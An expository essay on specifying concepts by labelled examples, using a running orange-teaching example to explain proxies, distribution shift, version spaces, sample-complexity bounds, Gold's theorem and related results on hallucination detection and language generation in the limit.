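# Specifying a Concept by Positive and Negative Examples: When It Works and When It Fails

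## What it means to specify a concept by examples

Specifying a concept by examples means showing a learner things that belong to a category and things that do not, instead of defining the category in words. Adults teach children many of their first words this way. Philosophers call the method ostensive definition. Engineers use a version of it, supervised learning, when they train a program on pictures that people have marked "cat" or "not cat". The method can fail even when the learner gets every example right, because any handful of examples fits more than one category.

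Teaching a learner to fetch oranges involves most of the difficulty of specifying a concept by examples. The teacher puts three oranges on a table, one after another, and says "orange" each time, then puts down a carrot and a green apple and says "not an orange" for both. The learner, who might be a child, an adult who speaks no English or a robot with a camera, then goes to find oranges alone. What the learner brings back depends on what it thinks the teacher meant, and the five examples fit many possible meanings.

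### Defining and pointing

The teacher could try a definition instead. Philosophers distinguish a word's extension, the class of all the things it applies to, from its intension, the characteristics that make something a member of that class. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, treats the extension as timeless, so "horse" covers every past, present and future horse, and nobody could show them all. He explains the intension in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nothing can be a member without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a member. For triangles, the full list of conditions is short: a closed figure, lying in a plane, with three straight sides. Being a fruit is necessary for being an orange, but far from sufficient.

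There is a stricter definition of "orange". Some quality rules in the US grading standards, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), apply only to common sweet oranges, identified by species as *Citrus sinensis*. This definition is precise, but it is almost useless for picking an orange from a fruit bowl, because people can't see a fruit's species. Most people who buy oranges couldn't have produced the definition, yet they buy the right fruit. Swartz points out that children know what they are talking about long before they can define any of the words they use. Programmers are in a similar position. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers it difficult if not impossible to write out by hand a rule for recognising a cat in a video, yet people can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples.

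People can instead point to an example, but the listener may misunderstand which concept it illustrates. In *Extensions and Intensions*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes someone who points at one tiger and says "tiger", which may leave the listener thinking of dangerous animals, male tigers, or yellow things. Words alone can also mislead, because "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" might bring giant hornets to mind. Yudkowsky advises using both, so that each excludes some of the misreadings the other allows.

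A middle course is to give directions for finding an example. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought a good chemistry book would define lithium by a procedure for obtaining it. The reader would find a mineral that turns a flame crimson, treat it with acid, pass a current through it, and end up with a piece of lithium. Someone teaching "orange" could likewise say "whatever is in the left-hand crate at the corner shop", though this would stop working if the shopkeeper moved the crates.

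### What the learner could take the teacher to mean

The *intended concept* is the category the teacher means to convey, which here is the edible fruit of the sweet orange tree. The three oranges are *positive examples*, and the carrot and the apple are *negative examples*. A *candidate concept* is any rule the learner could adopt for sorting things into oranges and non-oranges. The table shows how five such rules sort the objects from the lesson and four others the learner might meet later.

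| Candidate concept | The three oranges | Carrot | Green apple | Orange rubber ball | Persimmon | Wax orange | Green-skinned orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange-coloured thing | in | in | out | in | in | in | out |
| Round thing | in | out | in | in | in | in | in |
| Round, orange-coloured thing | in | out | out | in | in | in | out |
| Round, orange-coloured food | in | out | out | out | in | out | out |
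| Fruit of the sweet orange tree | in | out | out | out | out | out | in |

The carrot rules out "orange-coloured thing" and the apple rules out "round thing". The other three rules label all five training examples correctly, so each is a *consistent concept*. The teacher meant only one of them. The other two, "round, orange-coloured thing" and "round, orange-coloured food", are *proxies*, which match the intended concept on every example in the lesson but differ from it on some other objects.

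A proxy can wrongly exclude things as well as wrongly include them. Oranges from hot, humid places can be ready to eat while still partly green. Marketing rules that the European Commission published in 2011 allowed such fruit to be sold with more than a fifth of its skin green if it had enough juice. For most varieties, the minimum was 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for other oranges. The regulators used colour as a sign of ripeness but let juice content override it. A learner who has settled on "round and orange-coloured" has no second test to correct for colour.

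People also learn proxies, and can keep them for years. A reader who commented on *Extensions and Intensions* recalled a Korean woman who had spoken English for some time and correctly called stop signs and blood red, but was surprised to learn that pennies are not red. The reader explained that Korean puts the colours of pennies and blood in one category. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how long a misunderstanding can last if the case that would reveal it never comes up.

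The learner can adopt only a rule that it can represent. The set of concepts it can represent is its *hypothesis space*, which may not include the intended concept. If the robot with the camera can form only rules about images, and a good wax orange produces the same image as a real one, then none of its rules will separate the two. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) raises this problem for strawberries. The machine receives pixels, while the teacher is trying to convey something about the object that caused them. Human learners run into the same limit. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. More examples of *jeong* would do little for an outsider who lacks the ideas needed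 to represent it. Kim would first have to expand the listener's stock of ideas by explaining a good deal of Korean culture.

Suppose, though, that the learner can represent both "round, orange-coloured thing" and "fruit of the sweet orange tree". The five examples fit both concepts, so the choice between them depends on the learner's *prior*, the weight it gives each candidate concept before it sees any example. A grocer's child who has handled fruit since infancy gives little weight to a category that lumps fruit together with rubber balls. A program that has only ever sorted objects by shape and colour may give that category ten times the weight of the botanical one. Since both concepts account for all five labels, the ratio is still ten to one after the lesson, unless the program also draws conclusions from how the teacher chose the objects. Two learners can therefore receive the same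 lesson, make no mistakes and end up with different concepts. Yudkowsky states in *Magical Categories* that the training data alone do not determine which of the many compatible classifications a machine adopts, because that also depends on how the machine performs induction.

### Agreement in use

The teacher wants the learner to agree with the teacher's verdicts on cases that come up after training. Let *t*(*x*) be the teacher's verdict on an object *x*, and *h*(*x*) the learner's. The learner is consistent if *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for the five training examples on the table, which is easy to check. It succeeds if *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for the objects it will meet in use.

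That standard is lower than full agreement on every possible object. If the learner will only work in a shop that sells no persimmons, balls, wax fruit or green-skinned oranges, then "round, orange-coloured thing" will identify the oranges correctly, and the teacher may never find out that it is a proxy. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar point about image-recognition systems. They sort pictures in ways that are not quite human, and they are fooled by some doctored images that would fool no person, but they may still be reliable enough for real work, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. The essay raises much greater concern about relying on strange motivations in machines smarter than people, where a mistake could do far more harm than a mislabelled photograph.

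If the learner goes to a toy shop with the same concept, it comes back with a rubber ball. A difference like this between the kinds of cases in training and the kinds met in use is called a *distribution shift*. After such a shift, as Yudkowsky notes, past success no longer statistically guarantees future success. The learner may still succeed, since many shifts are harmless, such as a different brand of orange.

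Some shifts are more fundamental than a change of shop. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, discussed them with Filan in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features used to define a goal break down, as the ether did when physicists stopped believing in it. A plant breeder could cause a similar problem for "orange" by creating enough new hybrids. The teacher would then have no existing judgment for the learner to match, and would have to decide what the word should cover.

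### Sorting, producing and seeking

How much harm a proxy does also depends on how the learner uses it. The harm can differ greatly between sorting the cases that turn up, producing one new member of the concept, and searching for the best member or as many members as possible.

A learner might have to sort the oranges from the other items in a crate of 1,000: 983 ordinary oranges, 5 green-skinned oranges, 10 persimmons and 2 wax oranges. If it uses the proxy "round, orange-coloured thing", it wrongly rejects the 5 green-skinned oranges and wrongly keeps the persimmons and the wax oranges. That makes 17 errors, or 1.7 per cent, which is decent for many purposes. Both kinds of error count, and each kind of unusual item adds to the error rate only in proportion to how often it appears.

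Next the teacher asks for one orange. Rejecting the green-skinned ones now does no harm, because one good orange is enough. If the learner picks at random from the 995 items that pass its test, the chance of a wrong one is 12 in 995, about 1.2 per cent. But asking the learner to *produce* a member also lets it choose the case. If it can make an object as well as pick one, it could answer with anything the concept allows, including things that were never in any crate. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI) illustrates this with burritos. A teacher shows a machine five burritos and five other things and asks it for a sixth burrito. The concept has to be broad enough to include a burrito that is not a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of the five, but narrow enough to exclude one laced with botulinum toxin, even though none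 of the negative examples contained the toxin.

Then the teacher asks for the orange that will keep the longest. The learner searches the 995 items and picks a wax one, although wax oranges make up only 2 of the 1,000 items in the crate. The concept was 98.3 per cent accurate at sorting, but it fails every time on this request, because searching for the best member leads to the case where the proxy and the intended concept disagree. This doesn't happen with every request. If the teacher had asked for the sweetest orange, the learner would not have picked a wax one, though it might have picked a ripe persimmon.

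Asking for as many as possible is risky for a related reason. Soares compares it to linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under constraints, in which a best solution always lies at a corner of the space of options. A system that maximises a count pushes any property left out of the count to whatever extreme raises the count. If the system counts round, orange-coloured things regardless of size or taste, it gets the most from a given supply of material by making tiny orange beads.

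Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* distinguishes producing from seeking more formally. A concept classifies states of the world into positive and negative instances, sharply or by degrees. For an agent that accepts any good enough result, a "goal concept" describes the set of outcomes it should steer towards. The more general form is a utility function, which scores outcomes as better or worse. One real orange on the table would satisfy the first kind of agent, but for an agent with a utility function, it matters a great deal which outcome scores highest.

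### How the question entered AI alignment

In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, the question goes back at least to Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard considered Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and rejected written laws altogether, because they are inevitably ambiguous and someone has to judge how they apply. Instead, Hibbard proposed that simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build the result into far more intelligent machines as their basic values. Like the teacher who points to oranges instead of defining them, Hibbard wanted to specify happiness by examples, but for a very powerful learner.

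Yudkowsky (2008) criticised the plan in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and again in *Magical Categories* the same year, arguing that the learned category might include things that nobody would count as human happiness. Hibbard had already rejected the criticism in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), after seeing a draft of the chapter.

Later work treated the matter as a research problem. Soares called the general approach inductive value learning and noted how it differs from ordinary recognition. A visual system classifies images, but a system learning values has to classify outcomes, and it is not obvious what a labelled set of outcomes would look like. Around the same time, Yudkowsky and others on Arbital narrowed the problem to a single concept. The task in *Goal-concept identification* is to get a machine to give someone a real strawberry rather than a plastic one. The page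 sets aside whether the machine would mug somebody for the strawberry, what else people value, and any philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, people put strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam and label them, and after training the machine can supply objects of its own.

One Arbital reader doubted that this had isolated a problem, replying that it would be hard to think clearly about such problems until people were more specific about what goals and concepts are. The reader also suspected that the questions made sense only within at least some model of a powerful AI system. The orange task partly supports this objection, because the hypothesis space and the prior both belong to the learner, and a teacher who knows nothing about either can't tell which five objects to put on the table.

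## How labelled examples rule out candidate concepts

Each labelled example eliminates candidate concepts, as the carrot eliminated "orange-coloured thing". How close this brings the learner to the intended concept depends on which candidates were in the hypothesis space at the start. This is easiest to see when there are few enough candidates to count.

### A learner that can adopt any rule

Suppose the learner notices only four things about an object: whether it is orange-coloured, round, edible and tree-grown. Each has a yes or no answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of object. A candidate concept either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 candidate concepts. Most of them are strange, such as the one that includes only the kinds that oranges, carrots and orange life jackets belong to.

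The teacher shows this learner an orange, which has all four attributes, and then a carrot, a green apple and an orange rubber ball, all three labelled negative. Each label settles one kind of object and halves the number of consistent concepts, which falls from 65,536 to 4,096. But the labels don't help the learner classify any other kind. A pumpkin, for example, is orange-coloured, round and edible but doesn't grow on a tree. For each remaining concept that includes pumpkins, another excludes them and matches it on the other fifteen kinds, so 2,048 concepts include pumpkins and 2,048 exclude them. The same even split occurs for the other eleven kinds that the learner hasn't seen.

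Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version by the same kind of counting. If there are *n* possible cases and *k* possible answers, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit any *m* observed cases, and on each unseen case those functions divide equally among the *k* answers. In their example, the whole numbers from 0 to 18 are both the possible cases and the possible answers. A function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them return any given one of the 19 possible answers for 0. To prefer one answer, the learner needs a preference that the examples did not supply, which researchers call an *inductive bias*.

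Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with past problems cannot supply the bias by itself, because learning from them what sort of rule to expect is also a learning problem. The same count applies, with whole problems in place of single cases. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function, in which a creature survives the day only if it answers that day's question correctly. After three days, every survivor has given three right answers. If the original population contained all possible functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Experience does help real learners, but only because they did not start out evenly divided among all possible functions.

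### A learner limited to lists of attributes

The teacher repeats the lesson, but the learner now considers only rules of the form "has all of these attributes". A rule may require each of the four attributes, require its absence, or ignore it, which makes 3^4 = 81 rules. A rule that accepts nothing brings the total to 82. The same method gives 28 rules for three attributes in the lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)*.

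| Example | Rules left | Most specific rule | Most general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 82 | Accept nothing | Accept anything |
| Orange: yes | 16 | All four attributes | Accept anything |
| Carrot: no | 12 | All four attributes | Round; tree-grown |
| Green apple: no | 6 | All four attributes | Orange-coloured and round; orange-coloured and tree-grown |
| Orange rubber ball: no | 5 | All four attributes | Orange-coloured and tree-grown; orange-coloured, round and edible |

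The orange does the most work. It removes every rule that requires an absence, such as "not round", as well as the rule that accepts nothing. The 16 survivors each require some selection of the four attributes, from none of them to all. Four of these would accept a carrot, because they ask for nothing beyond orange colour and edibility, so the carrot removes them. The apple removes the six remaining rules that don't mention colour. The ball removes only "orange-coloured and round". These five rules are left:

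- orange-coloured and tree-grown
- orange-coloured, round and edible
- orange-coloured, round and tree-grown
- orange-coloured, edible and tree-grown
- orange-coloured, round, edible and tree-grown

All five candidate concepts classify 12 of the 16 kinds of object the same way, including eight kinds the learner has never seen. It now rejects life jackets and lemons, which are among those eight. The unrestricted learner saw the same four objects but could not classify life jackets or lemons, so the extra knowledge comes entirely from the restriction.

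The five rules still give different answers for four kinds of object. A pumpkin and an orange-coloured autumn leaf each count as an orange under one rule. An oval kumquat and a round, orange-coloured, inedible tree fruit each count under two. More examples could settle these cases, but a learner that has to choose before seeing them needs a prior over the five rules.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the set of rules still consistent with the examples the *version space*. A learner doesn't have to store all of it, because the rules in the last two columns of the table mark its boundaries. Every surviving rule is at least as broad as the most specific one and at least as narrow as one of the most general ones. The learner broadens the most specific rule just enough to accept any positive example it rejects, and narrows a general rule just enough to reject any negative example it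 accepts. The rule "orange-coloured and tree-grown" already rejected the ball, so it didn't change, but "orange-coloured and round" accepted the ball and needed a further requirement. Adding "edible" produced a new boundary rule, while adding "tree-grown" produced a narrower version of "orange-coloured and tree-grown", which lies inside the boundary.

The learner can also use the boundaries to identify objects that all the remaining rules classify the same way. Every remaining rule accepts an object if the most specific rule accepts it, and rejects an object if all of the most general rules reject it.

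Restricting the candidate concepts matters much more as the number of attributes grows. Yudkowsky's essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses an example from Mitchell's textbook, in which a learner predicts which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are 24 possible days, 109 rules that list requirements, and 16,777,216 concepts in all. With forty yes-or-no attributes, a learner limited to lists of requirements could find the right one after about 64 examples if each example ruled out half the remaining rules. That is an optimistic assumption (the rubber ball removed one rule out of six), and whether it holds depends on which cases the learner can ask about. A learner open to every concept would have to see every possible case, and there are more than a trillion. Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", if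 one compares the concepts excluded in advance with those the evidence excludes.

### When the intended concept is not in the space

A persimmon is orange-coloured, round, edible and tree-grown. When the teacher puts one on the table and says "not an orange", the five remaining rules all fail because each accepts it, so the version space is empty.

The learner describes a persimmon exactly as it describes an orange, so returning to the full set of 65,536 concepts would not help. It needs another attribute, such as whether the flesh comes in segments. Adding that attribute raises the number of list rules to 244, of which 16 fit the same five labelled objects, and all 16 require segments. A green-skinned orange, labelled positive, would then rule out the eight that specify skin colour, leaving eight that all include grapefruit.

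Until the learner sees the persimmon, nothing in the version space shows that the intended concept is missing. The green-skinned orange is a worse case, because it looks the same as a green apple on the original four attributes, and all five rules reject it. Agreement among the surviving rules is therefore good evidence only if the intended concept is one of them. Even an empty version space doesn't prove that the concept is missing, since a single mislabelled carrot could have emptied it.

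Some target concepts can't be expressed because of the form of the rules rather than the attributes. "Play when it is sunny or warm" fits Yudkowsky's tennis data, but no single list of requirements expresses it. An engineer could allow rules containing "or", and then exceptions, but each addition brings the learner closer to the unrestricted one, which could not classify pumpkins.

Choosing a small space isn't enough, because equally small spaces can fit the same examples and make different predictions. In the number example, Ebtekar and colleagues compare the 361 straight-line rules with a family of 361 cubic rules that all begin with the same two terms. Each family contains a rule that fits all three observations, but given 0, the straight-line rule returns 0 and the cubic rule returns 9. The cubic family looks contrived, but learning theory only gives a reason to prefer small families,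 not a way to tell which of two equally small ones contains the truth. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) instead recommends keeping a very large space and giving more weight to rules with short descriptions.

### How many random examples are enough

Even when the space contains the intended concept, a learner can fit its examples and be badly wrong elsewhere. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a learner that predicts whether papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. It repeats the label of any papaya in its training examples and labels every other papaya not tasty. It makes no errors in training, but if half of all papayas are tasty, it mislabels half of the new ones.

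For a finite hypothesis space *H* there is a standard guarantee against this. Let |*H*| be the number of rules, ε the error rate that the teacher is prepared to accept, and δ the accepted chance that the lesson goes wrong. If the number of random examples *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (1/ε) (ln |*H*| + ln (1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε.

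The proof is another elimination argument. A rule is bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad rule classifies one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it classifies all *m* correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them classifies all *m* examples correctly is at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). Setting that bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

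For the 82 rules, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 20 × (4.41 + 4.61), or about 181 examples. A rule that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has less than one chance in ten thousand of classifying 181 random examples correctly. Even if all 82 rules were wrong that often, the chance that at least one would classify every example correctly is under 1 per cent.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules, the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of rules. Forty attributes allow about 12 billion billion lists of requirements, yet 971 examples are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the space of all C++ programs of up to a billion bits, which is also finite. At the same ε and δ, that space would require about 14 billion examples.

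The formula also applies to the unrestricted learner, which has 65,536 candidate concepts and needs 314 examples. This is consistent with the even split, which applies only to kinds of object the learner has never seen. The guarantee is about average accuracy over everything the learner will meet, and after 314 random draws from the same source, most of what it meets will be of a kind it has already seen. With forty attributes this becomes impractical, because the unrestricted learner would need about 15 trillion examples.

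Many useful spaces of candidate concepts are infinite, because a rule such as "between 6 and 9 centimetres across" has endless variants. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measures such spaces by the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, the largest number of cases for which every possible labelling fits some rule in the space. This dimension is two for ranges of size, because no range includes the smallest and largest of three different-sized fruits but excludes the middle one. A lower dimension means a stronger bias, so the learner needs fewer examples.

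### What the guarantee assumes

The formula holds only if the intended concept is in the space, the labels are correct, and the examples are independent random draws. The teacher picked the objects on the table by hand, so the formula doesn't apply to that lesson.

Above all, the cases a rule is used on must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Haussler defines a rule's error as the probability that it disagrees with the intended concept on a random case from the same fixed distribution that supplied the sample. The result holds for any such distribution, even an unknown one.

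The crate of 1,000 items, two of them wax oranges, shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher wants anything with all four attributes, including persimmons, so that the target is among the 82 rules. The rule "orange-coloured and round" is then wrong only about the wax oranges, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. The chance that 181 random draws include no wax orange is about 70 per cent, so the rule will probably survive. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows an error rate of up to 5 per cent. But in a shop where half the oranges on display are wax, the same rule would misclassify half of them.

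If no kind of object is more than ten times as common in use as in training, the error rate can grow at most tenfold. Without some such limit, there is no general guarantee. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the training and test distributions might not even overlap.

What remains is a weaker bound, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out before improving on it:

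error in use ≤ training error + joint error + discrepancy.

The joint error is the lowest sum of error rates in training and in use that any single rule in the space can achieve. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from training to use, in how often the learner's rule disagrees with any other single rule in the space. In the wax-fruit shop, the training error is 0.2 per cent and the joint error is zero, since "all four attributes" is right in both places. The discrepancy is 49.8 per cent, because the learner's rule and the correct one disagree about half the shop's stock but only 0.2 per cent of the crate. The three terms add up to 50 per cent, which is the learner's actual error rate in the shop.

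The learner could estimate the discrepancy by looking around the shop, because that takes no labels, but it generally can't estimate the joint error this way. If "orange" in that shop meant only the wax kind, the joint error would be about 50 per cent, and no amount of unlabelled fruit would reveal it. Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective removes the training error from the bound, but the joint error stays. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee that covers arbitrary shifts has to assume some structure in the problem or let the learner decline to answer.

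*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that a teacher can sometimes do much better by choosing informative examples than by drawing typical ones from the distribution the learner will be tested on. The paper constructs concepts that each depend on a hidden key. Without the key, almost every label looks random to a learner with realistic computing power. The labels of a few special cases reveal the key, but random sampling almost never picks those cases. A learner trained only on them recovers the key and can then label everything. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), and the paper acknowledges that its construction is artificial.

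### Counting mistakes instead

Another kind of guarantee makes no assumption about where the cases come from. In online learning, the learner judges each case as it arrives, and the teacher then gives the correct answer. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes the halving algorithm, which keeps a list of all rules consistent with the answers so far and judges each new case by majority vote. When the majority is wrong, the algorithm removes at least half of the rules from the list. A learner that starts with |*H*| rules, one of them correct, can therefore make at most log₂ |*H*| mistakes.

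With the 82 rules, the learner makes at most six mistakes, however long it works. It makes the first on the first example, an orange, because only 16 of the 82 rules accept an orange. It gets the carrot right by 12 votes to 4, ties six to six on the apple, and gets the ball right by 5 to 1. With five rules left, it can make at most two more mistakes, as long as one of the five is correct. The unrestricted learner has a limit of 16 mistakes, one for each kind of object, so it might get every kind wrong once.

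Littlestone stresses that the limit holds even if an adversary picks the cases and their order. However, the limit doesn't predict when the mistakes will come. The learner might judge a million ordinary oranges correctly and still have both of its remaining mistakes ahead of it, because another ordinary orange can't rule out any of five rules that agree about ordinary oranges. The first pumpkin could come on any day. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an essay on what these guarantees offer AI safety, raises the concern that one of the errors could fall on a pivotal decision. The teacher's correction arrives only after the learner has acted, and if nothing like that decision has come up before, the earlier corrections give no reason to expect the right answer.

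## What positive and negative examples each contribute

A positive example, like the orange in the lesson with 82 rules, removes candidate concepts that are too narrow to include it. A negative example, like the three in that lesson, removes candidates that are broad enough to include it. So a learner that sees only oranges, however many, can never remove the rule "accept anything". Yet children learn many words from positive examples. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, observes that parents point out dogs all the time but are very unlikely to say "look at that non-dog". Whether positive examples alone are enough depends on the candidate concepts and on how the teacher picks the examples.

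### Learning from members alone

E. Mark Gold studied this problem for languages, treated as sets of sentences, in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), but the argument works for any sets. Suppose the candidate concepts are all the finite sets of whole numbers, plus one infinite set, the even numbers. The teacher secretly chooses one of these and shows the learner its members one at a time. The teacher can show them in any order and repeat them, but must eventually show every member. The learner names a concept after each example, and succeeds if it eventually names the right one and never changes its answer again.

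No learner can succeed with every concept in this family. If a teacher shows the number 2 over and over, a learner that succeeds with all the finite sets must eventually answer {2}, because this is how a teacher would present {2}. The teacher can then repeat 4 until the learner answers {2, 4}, then 6 until it answers {2, 4, 6}, and so on. The whole sequence includes every even number, so it is also a proper presentation of the even numbers, but the learner keeps returning to finite sets and never settles on "even numbers". If a different learner does settle on "even numbers" partway through, the teacher can repeat the latest number forever, and the learner is wrong about a finite set.

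*Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) states the general result that no learner can identify every language in a family that contains all the finite languages over some alphabet and at least one infinite one. The proof assumes nothing about how the learner works. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several scholars who thought the result applied only to learners without biases or with unlimited memory. For example, a learner might have a sensible bias to return to a narrower concept after 1,000 examples in a row that fit it. The teacher can defeat this learner by showing more than 1,000 such examples before each new even number.

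Any single concept is learnable in Gold's sense, because a learner that always answers "even numbers" is right whenever the teacher chose the even numbers. The difficulty comes from how the candidate concepts are related. Johnson mentions an infinite family that is trivially easy to learn because no two of its concepts share a member, so the first example identifies the concept.

### Why labels of both kinds are enough

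Now the teacher goes through all the whole numbers in some order and labels each one "yes" or "no". The learner lists its candidates, which is possible for any countable family (one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on). It always answers with the first candidate on the list that fits every label so far. Gold called this identification by enumeration.

If the intended concept is 500th on the list, each incorrect concept ahead of it misclassifies at least one number. That number eventually appears, and its label rules out the incorrect concept. At most 499 concepts need to be ruled out, so after a finite number of examples the learner reaches the intended concept and stays there.

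The same method can fail if the teacher shows only members. Suppose the teacher chose {2, 4}, but "even numbers" comes earlier on the list. The learner will only ever see 2s and 4s, which fit "even numbers", so it will never move on to {2, 4}. Labeling 6 as a non-member would correct the learner. Listing narrower concepts before broader ones doesn't solve the problem, because in this family infinitely many finite sets lie inside the even numbers, so "even numbers" would never get a place on the list.

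In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families of concepts a learner can identify from members alone. Each concept in the family must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that is not contained in any narrower concept (a proper subset of the first) in the family. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can adopt that concept without the risk that a narrower one was meant. The even numbers have no tell-tale in Gold's family, because any finite set of even numbers is itself a narrower concept in the family.

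Many useful families do meet the condition. If the candidates are ranges of size in whole millimetres, a 60 mm fruit and a 90 mm fruit form a tell-tale for "60 to 90 millimetres", since any range that includes both includes everything between them. Every finite family also meets the condition, because one can pick a member of the concept that each narrower rival leaves out, and a finite number of rivals needs only a finite number of picks. Among the 82 rules, an orange and an orange life jacket are a tell-tale for "orange-coloured", because that is the only attribute they share. A learner that adopts the narrowest rule covering both will correctly choose "orange-coloured", although "accept anything" still fits.

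### Detecting errors and producing new members

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied Gold's framework to the false statements that language models sometimes produce. In their setting, a detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle for good on the right verdict about whether everything the model produces is true. They proved that a detector can do this for exactly those families of possible sets of truths that a learner can identify from members alone.

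One half of the proof is easy, because a learner that has identified the truths can compare the model's statements with them. The other half shows how to identify the truths with a working detector. The learner runs the detector on each candidate set of truths in turn, as if the set were a model's output. The true statements rule out every candidate that omits a truth, and the detector rules out every candidate that includes a falsehood, so the first candidate to pass both tests is the right one. A detector would therefore supply the information that a learner lacks when it sees no negative examples.

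If the detector also receives labelled false statements, the task becomes possible for every countable family. The detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false, and report no errors until it finds one. If the model produces any falsehood, that statement will eventually appear among the labelled examples. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is fairly loose, because the proof assumes that every false statement eventually arrives with a correct label, while human raters label a tiny fraction of what a model could produce. The detector also can't distinguish a bad model from a good one until the first error turns up.

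Producing a new member of a concept is much easier than identifying the concept. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees only members of a concept and must output something new at each step. The learner succeeds if, after some point, all its outputs belong to the concept. They proved that a learner can succeed for every countable family of infinite sets.

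The reason is easy to see in a family where every candidate includes all the even numbers, some add a finite set of odd numbers, and one adds all the odd numbers. Gold's argument still shows that no learner can always name the concept. But a learner that only has to produce a new member can output even numbers it hasn't been shown, and it will never make a mistake. Most families have no such shared set. In the general method, the learner goes down its list and looks for candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. It then produces members of the last such candidate it has reached. Eventually the intended concept is one of these candidates, and any later one must lie inside it. From then on, the learner's output is correct, even if it never works out which concept the teacher chose.

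The drawback is that the learner may produce only a small part of the concept. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that the original method could cover a vanishing share of the intended set. A later method by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half for any countable family. No method can guarantee more, because the teacher's own examples may use up the other half. Panigrahi and colleagues also consider generators that keep making errors forever at a limited rate. Allowing these errors helps only with uncountable families, but not with all of them. For one family they construct, a teacher can prevent any generator from ever producing a correct item.

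All these results concern what happens in the limit, not how many examples the learner needs. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives the case of two concepts that share a finite number of members. If they share a million, the teacher can begin with those, and the generator can safely produce shared members too. When the shared members run out, the generator has to choose between the two concepts, and the teacher can make that choice wrong. A generator can therefore make its only mistake after a million correct outputs.

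For a finite family, Kleinberg and colleagues limit the number of mistakes to log₂ of the number of candidates, the same limit as for the halving algorithm. The generator gives each candidate a weight of one. It adds up the weights of the candidates that contain each unseen item, then outputs the item with the largest sum. When the teacher's next example arrives, the generator drops every candidate that excludes the example and doubles the weight of each candidate that includes it but excludes the generator's own output. The generator's item had at least as large a sum as the teacher's, so the weight dropped is at least the weight added, and the total never rises above the original number of candidates. Every mistake doubles the weight of the intended concept, which can't exceed that total. With 1,000 candidates, the generator makes at most nine mistakes, even though nobody tells it which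 outputs were wrong.

### When the examples are a sample of the concept

In Gold's model, the teacher can show the number 2 a thousand times to mislead the learner. Most teachers are more helpful, and a learner that knows how its examples were chosen can learn more from them. The learner benefits from an assumption about how often each example would appear if a given concept were the right one. Random order alone isn't enough, since Karbasi and colleagues report that their results also hold when examples arrive at random.

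The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum illustrated this with a number game, which Murphy retells. Someone thinks of a simple arithmetical concept that covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and reveals a few randomly chosen members. The first number, 16, suggests very little. After seeing 8, 2 and 64 as well, most people think of powers of two. "Even numbers" also fits all four examples, so ruling out concepts that don't fit can't explain why people prefer powers of two.

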